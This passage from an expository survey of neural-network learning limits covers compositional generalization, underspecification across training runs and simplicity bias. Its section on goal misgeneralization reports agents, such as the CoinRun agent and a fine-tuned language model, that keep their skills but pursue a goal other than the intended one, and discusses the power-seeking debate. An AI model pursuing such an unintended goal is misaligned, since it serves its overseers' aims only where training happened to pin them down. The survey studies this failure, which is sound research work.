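They trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, usually five times each, and tested them on several kinds of new command:

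| New commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

The last two scores differ because the left-turn action also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how to use it. The jump action occurred only in the answer to "jump".

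Even the successes had odd gaps. One network that did well on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

The "jump" test may not have been fair. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization, and Lake and Baroni conceded that the network may have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on other "jump" combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the network could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but it needed far more examples than a person would.

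A revised test by João Loula and colleagues used only rearrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that recurrent networks still failed to learn compositionally, and that convolutional networks did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors.

### What the training data must cover

Lake and Baroni had suggested a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a network is exposed to many learning environments with similar rules and can do well only by picking up what the rules have in common. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that a network trained by meta-learning showed human-like systematic generalization. This is strong evidence against the view that networks cannot be systematic. It is weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's own claim, because the systematicity came from a special choice of training tasks and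 not from the architecture.

In 2025 Redhardt, Akram and Schug reported that scaling can also lead to compositional generalization. Such results depend on the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual requirements in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Each part, or combination of parts, should appear in the training data in every position where it might appear in the test, and the combinations should be diverse enough.

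Pruthi and colleagues then measured what happens when the data are insufficient. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters and tested them on new sequences of the same functions. "Direct" models learned only from the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned from every intermediate result.

In one version, each function was a random substitution table that replaced every letter with another. Direct models fitted the training sequences perfectly but scored 0% on new sequences of the same length, even with only two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

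In another version, the functions were more natural operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and direct models often did well. But different sequences of these operations can give the same result. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, finding that letter and then discarding consonants gives the same answer as finding it and then sorting. Most of the direct models' apparent compositional skill came from such equivalences. They scored 70% when every test sequence was equivalent to some training sequence, and 4% when none was, even approximately.

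Step-by-step models had a different weakness, which direct models shared. Both became less accurate as the functions' positions in the test sequences diverged from those in training. Either kind of model may fail when a test sequence begins with a function that never came first in training. SCAN's "jump" is an extreme case, because in training it never appears next to any other word.

Pretraining on huge amounts of text fills many of these gaps, which makes large models harder to test. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a supposedly new combination may already be in the pretraining data, so they gave models all 16 examples of a simple rule and asked for a program that reproduces them. Each of four letters in the input controlled four cells of a grid. When each letter's cells formed a row, OpenAI's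 o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 96 out of 100 for finding the compositional rule. When the cells were scattered at random, it scored less than 1. Its programs still gave the right outputs, but they were nearly as long as a list of all the examples.

Rewarding correct outputs improves generalization to new combinations a little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four compositional tests, then applied reinforcement learning. On SCAN's longer commands, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy from 12% to 23%, barely above the best recurrent network of 2017. On CFQ, a test of translating questions into database queries, it raised the same model's accuracy from 81% to 84%.

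Reinforcement learning produced the gain mostly by making the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, as with the worked solutions for parity. In a separate test on SCAN's longer commands, the model produced a correct answer within ten attempts 23.8% of the time without reinforcement learning and 24.4% with it.

Neural networks have been able to learn to combine familiar parts since at least 2023, contrary to the prediction that they could not. Fodor and Pylyshyn's narrower claim that the architecture does not guarantee systematicity still holds, and networks can still lack abilities that their training data does not cover.

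### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In 2023, researchers still commonly asked whether language models could chain many steps together at all. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Faith and Fate* with multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each calculation as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

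Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy dropped to nearly zero on larger problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on wider or deeper ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. Training long past the point where accuracy stopped improving did not help either. That training cost $50,000 for the version without intermediate steps.

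In the models' written working, nearly all results in the first layers of the graph were correct, but hardly any in the deepest layers were. In most of the errors, the model applied the correct operation to inputs that were wrong because of earlier mistakes.

Dziri and colleagues thought the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen before. Some fragments give part of the answer with little calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Problems the models solved also contained pieces of calculation that were more common in the training data than those in problems they got wrong. When a fine-tuned model correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, its working contained an error 82.3% of the time. This evidence is suggestive but correlational, and the researchers could not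 look inside the models.

They also argued that failure was to be expected in theory. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result turns back into a right one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance that the result is right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As problems get longer, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, accuracy on long problems falls to about 9% or less.

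The mathematics is correct, but the forecast depends on c being small, which is reasonable only if a model recovers from mistakes by luck. A model that checks its work can do much better. If it corrects a tenth of its wrong results at each step, the limit is 91%.

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) notes that language models can now solve superhuman tasks but remain unreliable on new combinations of familiar problems. Their success on those tasks overturns the 2023 claim as a general limit on multi-step reasoning. The narrower finding still holds that fine-tuning GPT-3 on small problems, with or without the intermediate steps, did not teach it a method that extended to larger ones.

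### Function composition in one transformer layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions whose domains are large enough, whatever its training data. For example, suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n possible mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)), and n is the size of each function's domain.

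In the proof, three people divide up the prompt. Faye has the list of professions, Grace the list of mothers, and Xavier the question. All three know that the question concerns John, but only Xavier can receive messages. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send him the whole list of professions, which takes about n log₂ n bits if there are n possible professions. With a shorter message, two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would give a wrong answer for one of them.

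Now suppose that an attention layer could answer the question. Each of its H heads outputs a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another:

(sum of weights × values) / (sum of weights).

Each sum combines a part from Faye's text, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's, so Faye could compute her parts and send only those. If the values are lists of d numbers and each number has p bits of precision, her message takes H(d + 1)p bits. Xavier could add up the parts, finish the layer's calculation and get the answer. When H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, this contradicts the earlier result, so no such layer exists.

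For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, Faye's message would be 198,144 bits long, and the theorem applies once there are more than about 14,000 people. With 27,000 people, the layer must get at least one in six questions wrong, averaged over random lists. The theorem never guarantees an error rate above one third.

Chain of thought avoids the problem. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it can search the prompt for Helen's profession, so each step is a simple lookup. A second layer can in principle do the same internally, using the first layer's output. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for more than one layer, though they suspect that deeper models have the same weakness.

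They also prove that a one-layer model needs many written steps to follow a long enough chain of lookups. This number grows as √(n/Hdp), but with the proof's constants and the layer just described, it exceeds one only once n reaches about two billion.

Another of their results covers transformers with any fixed number of layers. A program can compute such a transformer's output on N tokens with memory proportional to log N, by recalculating values instead of storing them. Some problems probably need more memory, including deciding whether a series of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. If L ≠ NL, a standard but unproved assumption about memory, no fixed transformer can solve every large case of this problem in a single pass. The result does not establish how large the cases must be, and it does not cover models that write out their steps.

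Both theorems stand under these conditions. The one-layer theorem makes no forecast about practical language models, which have dozens of layers.

### Two-hop questions without written steps

Experiments are a better guide to whether those layers learn to compose facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to find the intermediate answer, 86, and then the element, radon, without writing anything in between. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

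Where the facts come from matters a great deal. In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off:

| Source of the facts | Two hops | Four hops or more |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 37–64% | 12% at most |
| The prompt, with invented names | At least 94% | 29% or chance at six hops |

The models had learned every fact in the memory test. On artificial graphs, they named a neighbour of a given node at least 99% of the time, but named a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, so size alone has not removed the drop in accuracy.

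Composing facts from the prompt also seems to take large models and a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the others was born. Only the largest transformers did better than guessing (about 50% correct, against 33%), and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The same models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the answer directly.

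Results on natural facts are hard to interpret because the training text may already contain the combined fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on people held out of the two-hop training examples. Even when the models correctly named a person's friend and gave that friend's birthday in separate answers, they usually could not answer a single question asking for the birthday of the person's friend.

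*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work on the cause. Models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly, but their higher layers then don't use it. The fact needed for the second hop may be stored in layers that the calculation has already passed.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, could avoid this by giving the model another chance to look up the second fact. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested them on questions whose intermediate entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen then built three looped variants that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of them were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When they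 were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined, even though they could still recall both facts.

Language models can combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, contrary to the claim that they cannot. The weaker prediction that they do so unreliably has held up so far, as has the prediction that they do worst when they must recall the facts from memory and the entity linking them never served as a link in training. It is not yet known whether a different architecture would fix this under ordinary training.

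### Composition outside the network

A model that can write and run code does not have to do the combining itself. Zhang and colleagues studied harnesses, the software that controls what a language model reads and which tools it can use. In the kind they prefer, the long input stays in a file, and the main model writes a program that cuts it into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and assembles the results. Each copy gets a short, familiar problem even if the whole task is new.

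They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on short tasks only, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, performance on the long tasks rose along with performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Training also carried over to new subjects with a similar structure, for example from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

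This works only if the strategy learned in training suits the new task and the model can already solve the pieces. A harness typical of coding agents did worse on tasks that required judging every part of a long text. On short inputs, the model had learned to read fixed portions of the text or to write out long lists by hand, and neither habit worked on longer inputs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could have replied that in these systems the combining is done by a conventional program with explicit symbols and rules, which they never doubted could be systematic. But their argument has lost most of its force as a forecast of what AI systems built around neural networks would be unable to do, because a network that can write such a program doesn't have to be systematic in the same way itself.

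## Equal training scores, different behaviour on new inputs

Training on short strings does not determine whether a network learns parity or the rule that stops at 19. The same problem arises whenever two rules agree on all the training inputs, including rules about which goal an AI system should pursue. Of the limits on learning, this one is the most closely related to misalignment.

### Two rules that fit the same choices

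Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, gives each feature a weight, and books the flight with the highest total. The user, Alice, has made two choices:

| Trip | Alice chose | Alice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | Non-stop, night, price 7 | One stop, night, price 4; one stop, day, price 8 |
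| Second | Non-stop, night, price 8 | One stop, night, price 5; one stop, day, price 7 |

Alice's true weights are −1 for price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict both of her choices equally well, because they also give the non-stop flight the higher score each time. The two sets of weights disagree when the options are a non-stop day flight at price 4 and a non-stop night flight at price 9. Alice's weights give these flights scores of −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The other weights give them scores of 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight.

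The general proof is short. If two possible targets agree on every training input but differ on some new input, the learner gets identical data whichever target is the true one. Its answer to the new input is therefore the same in both cases, and wrong in at least one. (If training involves chance, the probabilities of error in the two cases add up to at least 1.)

Unlike the cryptographic results, this proof needs no unproved assumption, and it covers every architecture and training method. More data helps only if it includes inputs where the two targets differ. The proof implies that several behaviours remain possible after training, but it doesn't give their probabilities, which depend on the learner's inductive bias.

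### A hundred copies of one language model

Repeating the training with only random details changed can show how much of a model's behaviour the data leave undetermined. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the model.

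On new MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses only words from it. This fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on HANS, but on several kinds of sentence where the shortcut fails, accuracy varied widely:

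| Change to the first sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Rearranging a sentence with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Turning a passive sentence into a false active one | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In McCoy and colleagues' results, training leaned heavily towards the shortcut. The average copy did far worse than guessing on swapped sentences, and all 100 failed on passives. This suggests that the choice among local minima was less arbitrary than they propose. They suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the model equally, which would make the choice essentially arbitrary.

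A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes evidence that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that generalized better are in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

### Underspecification in other applications

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its first example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference.

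For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second. In the paper's simulation, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in gradient descent.

They then retrained larger models with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training:

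| Model and task | Ordinary test | Test on new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT models resolving pronouns | 96.0–96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26–0.51 |

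Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. With BERT, both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected behaviour on new inputs. Picking the BERT model with the best score on the standard test, MNLI, would not have helped much on HANS, because the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.07 across 100 models.

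Underspecification explains the differences between runs, but those differences are not always the main problem. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy by an average of 56 points, far more than the spread between them, so most of the loss was common to every run. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.2 points.

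D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the ink reflected the surgeons' judgement, the most accurate predictor on that data would have to use it, and retraining with another seed would not remove the problem.

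### Variation between recent language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models more modern than BERT, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

Individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between two runs of the same model was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

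Increasing model size may reduce the variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' next-token probabilities. After diverging during training, larger models slowly became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent tokens than on rare ones, as one would expect if behaviour is more stable where there is more training data.

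Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores for one fine-tuned language model varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Studies that use a single fixed seed would miss this variation, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a survey in which 24 of 85 language-processing papers did so.

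Pretrained models therefore still vary between runs, although their overall scores are fairly steady. These studies mostly use familiar benchmarks, so they don't show whether runs of today's largest models would differ on a diagnostic set as much as BERT's did. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computing cost, and dozens of runs of a leading model would cost far more.

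### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, ambiguous training data can fail to determine which goal an agent appears to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. The layout varied across the 100,000 training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

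When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. An agent that got stuck would show a failure of capability instead.

"Run to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall there. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, but the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So in place of the coin, the part that chooses actions had learned to move right, and the part that estimates reward had learned to value reaching the wall.

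Some coins lie in the agent's path, so it collects many by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for random rightward moves. The difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored about the same when the coin was invisible.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of them, about 2,000 levels, greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and randomizing more helped further. The agent had little incentive to change, because if it missed the coin in a little under half of the randomized levels by running right, it missed only about 1% of the coins in training.

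Both sides of the misalignment debate can cite this experiment. One side can point out that the agent learned the wrong goal, consistently across seeds, even though the reward was correct throughout. The other can point out that training did not pick at random from the countless strategies that would collect the coin in all the training levels, including the randomized ones, and do something else in new levels. With a little relevant variety, training mostly produced an agent that went for the coin.

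The training levels have to vary in the right feature. The original levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin's position was fixed. A little variety is also not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

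### Which goal an agent learns

If inductive bias determines which of the goals that fit the training data an agent learns, it may be possible to predict that goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had not seen in training.

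The agents' choices were mostly consistent. When the researchers assigned each object a score for how strongly an agent preferred it, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held out for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. A model with a few parameters could predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history.

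Such patterns may not hold in other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines when training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the intended goal and a substitute conflict in a fraction α of the training levels. Pursuing the substitute then lowers average reward by at most α. If α is no more than ε, training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average could therefore produce an agent that pursues the substitute.

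The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not account for inductive bias. The researchers propose repeatedly searching for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and training on those. In theory this rules out the wrong goal, but in grid-world experiments it made the wrong goal less common and did not always prevent it. The method also requires the reward to be correct in the levels it finds.

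Language models can be made to misgeneralize in a similar way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels. The two characters were deliberately trained into the model, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens naturally.

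### Whether the wrong goal does harm

Shah and colleagues say much the same of their own examples, many of which they designed to produce misgeneralization. They call for systematic estimates of, for example, how often changing a feature that was fixed in training leads an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated penalties, whereas random movement would usually have scored about zero.

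*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case comes close to the misgeneralization that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many cases involve very simple systems. It adds that GPT-4o, given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, recognized that it should not pursue this whatever the consequences. This is evidence that it understands the intended goal, but an agent can understand a goal without acting on it in unfamiliar conditions.

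An agent that runs past a coin only loses points. The harm a wrong goal does depends on the goal and on what the system can do, and we can't infer either from the fact that the training data fitted more than one goal.

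## What the successful predictions share

The surviving predictions cover different learners and rest on different kinds of support:

| Prediction | Proved or conjectured | Main assumption | Learner | What gets round it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR | Proved | None | Single-layer perceptrons | A hidden layer | Holds |
| Networks cannot learn the parity of a large hidden subset of bits | Proved for noisy gradient descent, observed for SGD | Uniformly random inputs, labels that give only the final answer | Networks with ordinary initial weights | Intermediate labels, biased inputs, specially built networks | Holds |
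| Learning a class with a large SQ dimension takes an enormous number of queries | Proved | Answers of limited precision | Learners that see only averages | Access to single examples | Holds |
| Networks cannot learn to decrypt without the key | Proved, given the assumption | The cipher is secure | All polynomial-time learners | A flaw in the cipher | Holds for full-strength ciphers |
| Transformers trained on short parities fail on longer ones | Conjectured, with partial proofs | The model answers in a single pass | Transformers | Written steps, running code | Holds for direct answers |
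| Networks combine familiar parts unreliably | Conjectured, but proved for one attention layer | Training covers few of the combinations | Recurrent networks and transformers | Broader training data, written steps, running code | Holds in part |
| Equal training scores can hide different behaviour on new inputs | Proved | Two targets agree on every training input | All learners | Training inputs on which the targets differ | Holds |

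In most of these cases, the learner gets the same or nearly the same information from targets that require different answers. The gradients for two large parities differ by less than the sampling error. No efficient test can distinguish the output of a secure cipher from coin tosses. Parity and the rule that stops at 19 give every short training string the same label. A learner in this position must fail on some of the targets, whatever its inductive bias. The perceptron is different, because no setting of its weights computes XOR, so more information about the target would not help.

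Unlike the successful predictions, the prediction that neural networks would overfit relied on the size of the hypothesis space, which is a poor guide to what can be learned. Cipher families are comparatively small but still hard to learn, and a network learned four-digit addition even though its hypothesis space was enormous.

### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Turning a count into a probability requires deciding how much weight each possibility gets. The principle of indifference weights them equally when nothing is known to favour any of them. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this rule can give several answers to one question. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

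- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circle. If one endpoint is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side when the other endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
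- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method assumes a uniform distribution over a different quantity, whether endpoints, distances or midpoints. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. If a person chooses the endpoints by spinning a pointer twice, the answer is 1/3 because the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on the circle.

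The parity bound also involves a count, since it divides a fixed amount of signal among 2ⁿ subsets. But it counts possible targets, and it does not assume that the network is equally likely to output every function. However strongly a network is biased toward some functions, each function it computes can correlate well with only a few parities. When someone picks the hidden subset uniformly at random, the problem itself makes every target equally likely.

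That leaves the case of a fixed subset, such as the first 50 of 100 bits, which requires a fact about the network.

### The cost of symmetry

A fully connected network whose initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution treats all input positions alike, the symmetry described in the section on parity. If we swap bits 1 and 51 in every training example, along with the initial weights attached to them, every step of training goes exactly as before, with the two bits in each other's places. The swapped initial weights were just as likely as the original ones, so the network is as likely to succeed on the swapped task as on the original.

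The same reasoning applies to any reordering of the bits. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) turns this observation into a general bound on what a symmetric training method can learn.

They consider all the versions of a target that result from reordering the bits and flipping their signs. For a function h with a mean square of 1, one can average its squared correlation with these versions. The alignment C is the largest average that any h can achieve. If f̂(S) is the target's Fourier coefficient at S, then

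C = the maximum over k of (Σ f̂(S)² over subsets of k bits) / (number of subsets of k bits).

A parity of 50 bits out of 100 has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, and there are about 10²⁹ subsets of that size, so C is about 10⁻²⁹. A target that depends on one bit has C = 1/100.

Now train the network by gradient descent for T steps with learning rate η. Let R be a cap on the length of the network's gradient, and let τ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight at every step. If the inputs are uniformly random, the probability that the network's squared error ends up at least ε below that of always answering 0 is at most

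ηR√(TC)/(2τ) + C/ε.

Suppose that ηR is 100 times τ and training lasts a billion steps. A network of any depth then has about a 5 in a billion chance of improving by even 0.01 on the specific parity of the first 50 bits.

The bound also covers targets that are not parities. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that a fully connected network whose initial weights are symmetric around zero can efficiently do slightly better than always answering 0 only if the target has a noticeable Fourier coefficient on a set containing very few or almost all of the bits. For every target with such a coefficient, a two-layer network can do this from some symmetric choice of initial weights. Extra depth therefore doesn't widen the range of targets on which these networks can efficiently beat that baseline.

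Sign symmetry can make a target hard to learn even when there is no hidden subset. One example is the sum of all the bits modulo 8, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Ordinary initial weights treat +1 and −1 alike, so a network that learns this target could also learn it after the signs of some inputs are secretly flipped. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that learning the flipped version from noisy labels is at least as hard as learning a parity from noisy labels. If learning parities this way is hard, which is unproved, SGD cannot learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time on such a network. The result does not require adding noise to the gradients.

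The main bound, by contrast, requires added noise, which can itself hinder training. It also requires that reordering the inputs leave their distribution unchanged, as it does for random bits. Photographs do not meet this condition because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and shuffling the pixels breaks that pattern. Other architectures also have less symmetry. For instance, training a convolutional network can treat shifted images alike without treating all reorderings of the pixels alike.

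### Counting weights instead of functions

The overfitting count treated every function that fitted the training data equally. No symmetry supports this, because nothing about a network or its initial weights makes these functions interchangeable. Training changes weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how uneven this is for functions that label each string of seven bits 0 or 1. The 128 possible strings allow about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. About 2 × 10¹⁹ of them fit a training set of 64 strings, and a learner that picks one of those uniformly at random does no better than chance on the other 64 strings.

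A network with random weights is much more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while the probability of computing any particular one falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel, so a random network's function is about equally likely to have any complexity.

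A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would not be enough. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues created a weaker preference by increasing the spread of the initial weights in networks with a particular activation function. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more likely. After training, these networks generalized much worse on simple targets than networks with smaller initial weights. Larger initial weights also increased errors on two standard image datasets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

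A small example shows why counting weight settings can favour the right function. Take a network with five inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and a single output, and let each of its 60 weights be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose two hidden units are enough to compute the target. If the output weights of the other eight units are 0, their 40 incoming weights can take any values without affecting the result. At least 3⁴⁰ of the 3⁶⁰ weight settings therefore compute the target, or about one in 3.5 billion.

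Now we draw weights at random until they fit 300 random examples. A network that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits all 300 with probability at most 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is far below one in 3.5 billion, so networks this bad make up, on average, less than one in 15,000 of those that fit. The count now predicts success, even though we still don't know which network we will draw.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024 for weights limited to a fixed set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the target, a randomly drawn network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about

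wdWD/n,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so when wd is much smaller than W, it can generalize from far fewer examples than it has weights. A version of the theorem allows some of the training labels to be wrong.

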